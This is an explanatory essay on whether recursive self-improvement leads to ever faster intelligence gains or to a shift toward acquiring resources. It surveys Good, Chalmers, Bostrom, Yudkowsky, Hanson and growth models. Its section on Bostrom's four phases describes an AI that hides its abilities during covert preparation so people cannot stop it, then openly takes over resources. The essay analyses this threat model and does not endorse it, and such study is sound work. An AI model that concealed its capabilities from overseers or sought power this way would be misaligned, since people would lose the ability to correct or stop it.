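# After recursive self-improvement: continued intelligence gains or a shift to resource use

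## What does it mean to ask what follows recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. People may still do part of the work. If the process makes AI capabilities rise very fast, the result is an intelligence explosion. Much of the literature is about whether such an explosion could happen, how quickly it would go and how dangerous it would be. Less of it is about what would come afterwards. AI systems might keep becoming more intelligent. They, or the people who own them, might turn instead to gathering energy, materials and machines. The two might also happen at the same time, in which case the shift to gathering resources would not have to wait for self-improvement to end.

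### Good's argument and where it stops

The classic version of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

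The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into a series of numbered steps. A machine more intelligent than its makers builds a successor that is more intelligent again by at least some fixed amount, and the successor does the same. After enough rounds there is superintelligence, which Chalmers takes to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. For example, a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these gains continued forever, they would compound to only about 21%, far short of superintelligence.

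Chalmers also notes that the thesis need not hold indefinitely. It could hold for, say, a hundred generations, as long as a hundred are enough. This makes the argument easier to defend, but the argument still leaves open whether the chain would break at generation 101 and what the most advanced machines would do. The conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, active prevention, or a lack of inclination to build the next machine.

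Good left open what would follow. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and thought that either utopia or human extermination might follow. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but he meant a ceiling at roughly the level of gifted humans, so we can't infer from this how far machines could surpass that level. In the same essay, he considered a selfish machine that might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example "by becoming larger". A larger machine needs more parts and more power, so his remedy combines intelligence gains with greater resource use, which the question of what comes next tries to separate. He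 also wrote that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way", a line that organism.earth reprints in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Yudkowsky (2013) later proposed, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking power a system gains when it uses its thinking power to improve itself. He compared this with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron releases more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it releases fewer than one. The growth equations that researchers now use for AI have a similar threshold.

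### Terms and measures

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a wide and a narrow sense. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from AI giving researchers a little help to AI doing all the work, including cases where the gains quickly fade. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states, "We are not there yet." The wide sense is more useful for asking what follows, because the process could change direction long before AI research stops involving humans.

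Recursive self-improvement in the wide sense is already under way. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion but are probably getting close. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that several companies, including one called Recursive, now exist mainly to pursue recursive self-improvement.

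Researchers agree less about what counts as an explosion. Chan and colleagues require a dramatic acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a survey study, defines it as AI building ever better AI, which produces exponential growth in capabilities. Exponential growth means a constant percentage gain per year, so a process can meet the second definition without speeding up in percentage terms. According to the survey study, many AI researchers reject the whole notion.

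A related term, takeoff, means the transition, at any speed, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It could take decades or, on some accounts, days.

The usual unit for measuring this progress is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If the total power of a company's chips grows tenfold while better algorithms let each chip do ten times as much useful work, effective compute grows a hundredfold. The company can then do what would have taken a hundred times its old hardware running its old software. Because the totals soon get unwieldy, people count in orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten. A hundredfold gain is two orders of magnitude, and each one is about 3.3 doublings.

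*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimated that the raw computation used in leading training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold, for a combined gain of more than one order of magnitude a year. Five or six orders of magnitude separate GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, from GPT-4, which in 2023 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

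Effective compute is only a stand-in for intelligence. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at every kind of intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Where answers can't be graded reliably, performance may level off however much compute is available.

### Three loops

AI can improve AI by more than one route. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

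In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, synthetic data and ways to use a trained model. The improved system then works on the next round of improvements, and all of this can run on chips the company already has.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the work of researchers and designers at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories can produce better chips. Better chips lead to more capable AI, which then does more chip research and design.

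The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and operate the chip factories. The extra chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the three loops in roughly this order, and one cycle of the first loop takes far less time than one cycle of the last.

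Only the software loop leaves the physical world mostly unchanged. Once the chip production loop is running, an AI improves itself partly by digging mines and pouring concrete. This makes it hard to treat intelligence and resources as alternatives, since gathering resources is one way to become more intelligent.

### Two meanings of a shift to resource use

A "shift to resource use" can therefore include efforts to increase intelligence. Resource acquisition means gaining chips, energy, materials and machines for any purpose, including producing more intelligence. A data centre built to train a successor is an example, and so is the hardware in the fastest scenario that Yudkowsky describes. In that scenario, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals computing power. When those easy gains run out, it orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, uses them to make molecular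 factories, and uses the factories to make much faster processors. The AI acquires and transforms a lot of material, and it first uses that material to increase its capacity to think.

The other purpose is final use, which means spending resources on what an agent values for its own sake. The agent may be an AI, or the company, government or public that the AI works for. If people own the machines, final use might mean medicine, housing and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, which is one of the hopes in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If an AI with its own goals is in charge, final use means turning matter into whatever that AI values. In either case, the resources no longer help make the next system smarter.

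Some growth fits neither description at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes an industrial explosion, in which machines extract materials, assemble robots and build more factories and power plants with hardly any human labour. A solar farm that powers a robot factory is an investment in industry as a whole, and its owner can decide later whether the output goes to AI research or to something the owner wants for its own sake. In an unusual case, an agent that values knowledge above everything else might count a smarter successor as final use.

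The answer depends on this distinction. If "turning to resources" means building more chips, the intelligence explosion may just be continuing by slower means, whereas putting resources to final use would mean it has ended.

### Four trajectories

In outline, the possibilities are these:

- Continued acceleration: each gain in capability arrives sooner than the one before.
- A plateau: the gains shrink until capability barely moves.
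- A switch to resources: intelligence gains slow down, and effort moves into acquiring physical resources or spending them.
- Parallel growth: intelligence and physical resources grow over the same period, often because each feeds the other.

Continued acceleration would show up as shrinking doubling times. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete on their own used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. But one change of pace is weak evidence of a lasting trend, and the same progress can look different depending on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. It is therefore safer to check several measures before concluding that an intelligence explosion has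 begun or ended.

On a plateau, test scores and software efficiency would level off even as the number of AI researchers, human or artificial, kept rising. Anthropic describes a scenario like this, in which returns to scale diminish or chips and electricity run short, but considers it unlikely. Ord stresses that an intelligence explosion could stall well below the highest possible intelligence, perhaps because of some limitation in the AI that started it, so a plateau would not show that AI had reached that maximum.

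A switch to resource use at first looks like a plateau in intelligence. Then electricity generation, metal mining, and the production of factories and robots start to rise. The purest form would have two distinct phases, the first almost entirely intelligence gains and the second almost entirely resource acquisition or final use. To tell which kind of resource use was happening, an observer would have to track where the output goes, because new chips that go straight back into AI research are still part of the self-improvement loop.

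A pause in intelligence gains is easy to mistake for a lasting shift to resource use. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and the chip feedback loops start slowly some time later and eventually become extremely fast. An observer during the lull would see flat capabilities and a lot of construction, and could reasonably report a shift to resource use. Later, that construction would make capabilities climb again.

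In parallel growth, both sets of curves rise together, and money and effort go into each. The recent past resembles a mild version of this, since computing power and algorithms have both been improving severalfold each year.

However, outsiders would see resource growth more easily than software gains. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that these companies could automate a substantial part of their research without anyone outside noticing. Power stations are much harder to hide. An outside observer could therefore miss a long run of software gains, notice only the construction, and conclude that resource growth had replaced intelligence growth when both had continued throughout.

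## Where does the idea of a two-phase sequence come from?

The picture of an AI that first becomes far more intelligent and then remakes the physical world comes largely from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In both of their accounts, though, the AI becomes more intelligent again once it has gathered more hardware, so the two phases aren't cleanly separated. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought instead that machine intelligence and the physical economy would expand together.

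### Bostrom's four phases

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how a superintelligent machine that wanted power could get it, in a world where it has no equals yet. His scenario has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence but at first relies on human programmers for most of the work. The phase ends when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are.
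2. **Recursive self-improvement.** Each improvement now also improves the system that makes the next one, and capability soars. By the end of the phase, the AI far exceeds human ability at AI research, strategy, technology and several other skills that matter for gaining power.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities while it gathers the means to carry the plan out. This phase ends when the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy.
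4. **Overt implementation.** The AI pursues its goals openly and at full scale. Its construction projects might cover the Earth's surface with power plants, computing facilities and rocket launch sites within days or weeks. In the next chapter, Bostrom has such an expansion continue into space for billions of years, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach.

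Self-improvement comes before physical action partly because it gives the AI its other abilities. A seed AI might be excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at planning or dealing with people. Bostrom argues that if it is good enough at raising its own intelligence, it can develop whatever skills it lacks. He thinks it would need very little physical help to get through the preparation phase, although a superintelligence will eventually need some way to act on the world.

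The other reason is that if an AI started huge construction projects while people could still stop it, they probably would. It therefore has a reason to avoid notice until it is strong, and improving software is much less noticeable than building factories.

The order of the two phases depends partly on whether the AI faces opposition. Bostrom says that for an agent with no competitors, the exact level of capability hardly matters above some minimum, because the agent can acquire the rest over time. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, this minimum appears to be low. Human intelligence would be enough for a patient, well-coordinated agent without rivals to take over much of the reachable universe. Such an agent could start building early and become more intelligent along the way. So the order in Bostrom's scenario comes from the AI's situation,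 in which it has opponents and can improve its software quickly, rather than from a general rule that a mind must finish improving before it can use matter.

The scenario also assumes that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over nature, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks whether the better comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't run the world. If Davis is right, the second phase could produce a brilliant machine that still needed years to accumulate equipment, money and experience before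 it could do much. Physical growth would then have to start earlier than the scenario suggests.

Even on Bostrom's own assumptions, the phases overlap. In the third phase, the AI may acquire more hardware and knowledge, which he says would further increase its intellectual superiority. The fourth phase includes building supercomputers, but Bostrom doesn't specify whether these would serve the AI's final goals, for example by running simulated minds that it values, or make the AI more intelligent. He says that the AI is "strongly superintelligent" by the end of the second phase, but not that it has no improvements left to make. When he discusses motives in the next chapter, he counts both greater intelligence and more resources among the things that almost any agent would find useful, which doesn't settle the order either.

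Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details, which he offers only as an illustration. The order has lasted anyway. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, also puts a surge in AI research before a boom in robot-building.

### Yudkowsky's reactor

Bostrom's phases describe what the AI does at each stage. A year earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had focused on the returns that would keep such a process going. He compared it to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, the first artificial reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions one neutron causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1.

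Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were "delayed", meaning that they came from the later breakdown of fission products. The rest were "prompt" neutrons, released immediately by fission. Counting only the prompt neutrons, k was about 0.995, so the reaction needed the delayed ones to sustain itself. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both k and the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes.

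Yudkowsky uses k, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction, as a metaphor for the return on cognitive reinvestment, without arguing that intelligence must behave like uranium. He describes three regimes.

In the first, the **intelligence fizzle**, k is below 1. The argument for it is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If an AI puts in an amount of work w, it gets back only log(w). Suppose w is 1,000. Using natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Adding that to the original work and trying again gives 6.915, and further rounds barely change the result. In Yudkowsky's version of this future, millions of artificial geniuses would accomplish only slightly more than one, so nobody would think them worth building. Chip-makers would also lose their reason to build new factories, because faster chips would achieve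 so little. An intelligence fizzle therefore needn't lead to a resource boom, and could remove one of the main reasons for one.

The second regime is the **intelligence combustion**, where k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvest what they discover and produce. On this view, AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and most progress in AI would come from the whole economy rather than from one system improving itself. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

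The third is the **intelligence explosion**, in which prompt k is far above 1. Here an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that goes on to build molecular factories belongs to this regime.

In that scenario, the AI starts with its software, turns to existing hardware, builds new infrastructure with faster processors once the easy gains run out, and then goes back to improving its intelligence. Yudkowsky has the AI build things in order to think better, though the building stage viewed alone could look like a shift from intelligence gains to resource use. The AI never stops improving itself in the scenario to spend its resources on something else. He compares it to any rational investor, which puts its effort wherever it expects the highest return. That explains why it would turn from software to factories when the easy software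 gains are gone, and it is also a reason to expect it to turn back when new processors make better software possible.

Another possibility is that chip factories correspond to the reactor's delayed neutrons. Software gains alone might then fall just short of sustaining themselves, while software and factories together exceed the threshold. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would involve physical growth from the beginning and go only as fast as people or machines could build factories.

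Acquiring resources can even start the intelligence explosion. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. Then it gets 10,000 times as much computing power, perhaps by renting it. Even if this made the AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years of work would shrink to about five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger stock of computers. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile that isn't yet critical, where the rules of the reaction stay the same but the extra material can make the chain reaction grow.

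His evidence for the third regime comes mostly from human evolution. It apparently didn't take exponentially more natural selection to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than to reach *Homo erectus*, which suggests that the returns on improving a brain don't drop sharply as it approaches the human level. He also points out that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. These are reasons to doubt that progress must stall near human intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence about how long the gains would continue above it. We can't tell from them whether better software would be enough for an AI to reach superintelligence or whether it would also need a lot of new hardware.

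### Hanson's economy

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong about where the growth would happen. They debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for extremely rapid self-improvement. As Hanson described Yudkowsky's claim, a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to powerful enough to take over the world within a few weeks, mostly by its own internal efforts.

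Hanson compared this to an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood unusually early that computers could be used to improve computer tools, and he had a skilled team working on that. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without coming close to taking over an industry. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

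Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because a better mouse doesn't redesign its user's brain, whereas an AI could change the thing that does the designing. Engelbart's failure therefore provides little evidence about a system that can improve its own methods of thought. It is better evidence against the weaker claim that a small group with the right idea and a head start will naturally leave everyone else behind.

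Much of the disagreement is about trade. Yudkowsky contrasts his own scenario with a distributed future in which AIs are similar enough to exchange software improvements, and a company earns more by selling an innovation widely than by keeping it secret. Companies that fall behind can buy or copy what the leaders have learned. He compares this to China's economy, which was growing at about 8% a year, faster than Australia's 3%, because it could cheaply import existing knowledge. Chimpanzees could not import the genetic changes that improved human brains, so they fell further and further behind.

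Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the second case, mainly because he thought the returns on self-improvement would be very large. If a project's progress accelerates enough, a seven-day lead can become impossible to close. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared methods, which made Hanson's alternative more plausible to him.

The order of events also depends on whether a project keeps its improvements private or sells them. If it keeps them private, it can become much more intelligent before the outside economy changes, which makes a separate first phase possible. If it sells them, they start to affect production immediately, and the project will probably spend some of the income on more computers.

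Hanson's forecast came from economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years during the hunter-gatherer era. Farming communities then doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. The two transitions sped up growth by factors of roughly 250 and 60. If another transition followed the same pattern, he wrote, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double.

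Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives a slower version of the forecast, with doubling times between a month and a year, and cites a 1998 paper by Hanson for it. The difference seems to reflect different dates and methods, and Hanson insisted on "a week to month" during the 2008 debate. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so the historical pattern falls between the two forecasts. The pattern is thin evidence because it rests on only two measured transitions. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson calls such history a "useful if weak" guide, though he adds the arrival of humans as a third example. He also argues that the gains spread more equally with each of the three transitions, and so doubts that one AI project would keep all the gains.

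He had a separate argument for why machine intelligence could cause such a jump. Because of diminishing returns, he thought no breakthrough in a single small sector could do it. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the US economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries, by contrast, goes directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work would therefore affect almost everything, and he gave three reasons why growth would speed up:

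- Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. This alone might double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a machine worker would fall quickly too.
- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, which would make computers improve faster than before.

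Intelligence and resources grow together in this picture because the workers are physical products. More output pays for more computers, and more computers mean more minds to do research and run businesses. Those minds produce more output and find cheaper ways to make computers. In the abstract of his 1998 paper on explosive growth, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson describes a fast growth mode in which the world's total wealth limits investment. An economy in that mode can't finish becoming more intelligent before it grows physically, because physical growth funds the extra minds.

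But "intelligence" here mostly means the total amount of thinking. Hanson says his forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. The economy could double every month with billions of artificial workers, each about as clever as a human. Yudkowsky objected that this treats minds as black boxes that become cheaper and more numerous but never get redesigned. He pointed out that 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 100 researchers could do in a century, and that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. His objection doesn't much weaken Hanson's argument for rapid economic growth, but it shows that the argument can't rule out a separate, much faster rise in the quality of individual minds.

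Hanson expected the first machine workers to be emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes this prediction look dated. According to the same essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of a gradual takeoff with a 2018 post that revisited some of Hanson's arguments. But the three reasons for faster growth apply to any software that can do most of the mental work people do and is cheap to copy, not just to emulations.

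### What a clean sequence would require

Bostrom's scenario gives a clean sequence only if self-improvement in the second phase brings the AI close to its maximum intelligence, so that the hardware it acquires later adds almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about new hardware increasing its superiority. The sequence also requires that Davis's objection is wrong and that intelligence alone can prepare the way for large-scale physical action. Finally, people must be able to stop a weak AI but fail to notice it becoming a strong one. If they couldn't stop a weak AI, it would have less reason to wait, and if they noticed it becoming strong, it might never reach the later phases.

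In Yudkowsky's terms, a two-phase sequence would require k to stay well above 1 while the AI improves its software, then fall below 1 for further gains in intelligence even as the AI builds better processors. Construction would also have to remain worthwhile for some other purpose. He accepts that physical law limits both what a mind can do on finite hardware and how much hardware anyone can assemble in a given time, but he expects both limits to be very high compared with human brains. The two phases would separate cleanly only if the first limit took effect long before the second. Otherwise, each new round of building would continue to make the AI more intelligent.

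To accept a two-phase sequence, Hanson would have to give up most of his view and believe that one project could keep its improvements to itself and make most of its progress without buying many more computers. His own premises come closest to two phases at the scale of the whole economy. He thinks that innovators tend to exhaust the easy ideas, so growth might eventually come mainly from building more of the same machines, though any that could think would still add to the total amount of thinking.

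## Can self-improvement keep accelerating?

Fermi's reactor had a fixed multiplication factor, so its output doubled every two minutes for as long as it ran. AI that improves itself might not keep to a fixed doubling time. Each new system affects how well the next round of research goes, so the doublings could come faster and faster, or they could slow down as the remaining improvements get harder. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offers a simple rule for thinking about this:

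rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The pace of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

Bostrom expects the effort put into improving AI to increase once AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI does more of the work. He calls the point where the AI supplies most of the effort the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary organisation is from this point. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast,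 which is a feedback loop too small to notice.

Recalcitrance is harder to guess. Bostrom thinks it could be low, because a project can buy more hardware, have its AI read everything people have written, or find one last missing insight. A participant in the reading group objected that a project would probably use up these easy gains on the way to human-level AI. Language models support the objection, since they learned from much of the internet long before they could do research. More effort doesn't always bring faster progress. The guide finds surprisingly little relationship between government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, and several measures of how the technologies improved.

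Bostrom's rule is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict growth until we know how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves. Suppose AI does all the research and its effort is proportional to its capability, A. If recalcitrance stays constant, A grows at a rate proportional to A. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of A, the rate is proportional to √A. If each doubling of A halves recalcitrance, the rate is proportional to A².

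### The growth equation

A single equation covers all these cases:

dA/dt = kA^φ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which capability changes, and k sets the overall speed. (It is not the reactor's multiplication factor, which happens to have the same letter.) The growth exponent φ determines the shape of the curve. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate. With k = 1 per year and A = 1 at the start, the results are:

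| φ | Solution (t in years) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | about 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 | the same time as the last |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | unbounded | no value | half as long as the last |

When φ is 2, capability reaches 10 after nine-tenths of a year and 100 with less than four days left in the year. It passes every finite level before the year ends. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which in these models means only that the curve approaches a vertical line but never crosses it.

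Any exponent above 1 eventually leads to a singularity, though it may be far off. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the singularity comes at time n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore puts it 100 years away. After the first year, capability would be 2.73 times its starting level, compared with 2.72 for an exponent of exactly 1, a difference too small for any existing AI test to detect.

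Human population growth accelerated in this way for a long time. From about 200 million people in the year 0, the population took 1,100 years to double, and the next doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population, which corresponds to a φ of 2. But population growth peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since, so many centuries of acceleration were a poor guide to the next fifty years.

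### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models of AI research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, as part of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two letters stand for two ways in which research gets less productive:

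- **λ (duplicated effort)** is at most 1. If it is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because they repeat each other's work and get in each other's way.
- **β (ideas getting harder to find)** is above 0. If it is 0.5, then once the software is four times as efficient, the same team achieves only half the percentage growth it did before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

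AI changes this because software can supply the researchers. If a company devotes an amount of computing power C to running AI researchers, its research labour is L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the number and quality of chips are fixed, everything except the power of A is constant, so φ = 1 + λ − β. Extra AI labour adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ > β or, since β is positive, when λ/β > 1.

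The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. If labour and software efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, the gains from extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty. Software efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as labour, so each doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of efficiency. Published estimates of r for software are mostly near or somewhat above 1, with wide ranges.

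φ and r always give the same result for whether progress accelerates, but they can give different results for how sharply. An r of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which makes φ 1.5, or from λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, which makes φ only 1.1. With k = 1 per year, the singularity would be two years away in the first case and ten in the second. It is easy to confuse φ with r, partly because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is called φ here.

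Ord also points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers who need not become any cleverer, which isn't really an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably improve both its efficiency and its intelligence.

The derivation assumes that C stays fixed, and dropping this assumption can change the outcome. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a toy model in which computers produce knowledge in proportion to their total computing power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if more computers are also built in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and the result is a singularity.

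Davidson and colleagues add together the values of r for software, chip technology and chip production. Loops that are too weak to accelerate alone may therefore accelerate together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include a second kind of feedback, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, so the date deserves little weight. Its structure matters more because it expresses mathematically the possibility that software gains sustain themselves only with help from factories.

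### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^φ, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Toby Ord showed in August 2026 that this follows from the choice of equation rather than from feedback in general. He starts with the broader form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these times. There is a singularity if the sum is finite; otherwise A keeps rising forever but has a finite value at every date.

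His main example is dA/dt = A log(A). Here A grows faster than any exponential because its percentage growth rate, log(A), keeps rising. But the rate rises too slowly for A to reach infinity in finite time. The solution is double exponential, meaning that time appears in the exponent of an exponent.

Since log(1) is 0, A never grows under this equation if it starts at 1. Moravec's 2003 note avoids this problem by using dA/dt = A(1 + log(A)). With natural logarithms and a start at 1, A is about 5.6 after one year, 595 after two and 194 million after three. Ordinary exponential growth would have reached about 20 after three years. If we square the expression in brackets, the singularity returns and occurs after one year.

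Ord thinks growth like A log(A), where A is the number of AI researchers, could happen if the researchers helped one another a little. If each one's contribution rises with log(A) because ideas spread between them, total progress is proportional to A log(A). The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured the same form in 2003, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of that range. Ord says this possibility would matter little if continuous equations fully described the process.

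Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Solomonoff, whose own equations had a singularity, wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. A singularity is therefore useful mainly because it gives a date before which something missing from the model must take over. A double exponential gives no such date, though reaching 194 million after three years suggests that growth could not keep following that curve either.

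### The time each round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use each tiny gain immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the squeal when a microphone picks up its own sound from a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

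Suppose that each cycle of self-improvement takes one year and adds A² to capability, A. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, it becomes infinite at the end of the first year. The stepwise version still grows extremely fast, but it can't have a singularity, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. This is true for any function f, however steep, as long as the steps stay the same length.

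A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds of self-improvement in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and faster computers speed up that work. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

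Yudkowsky used the same figures on a mailing list in 1996, and Hanson (1996) replied that computer power isn't the same as being smart. Yudkowsky (1998) later said he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback. He agreed that it wasn't a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

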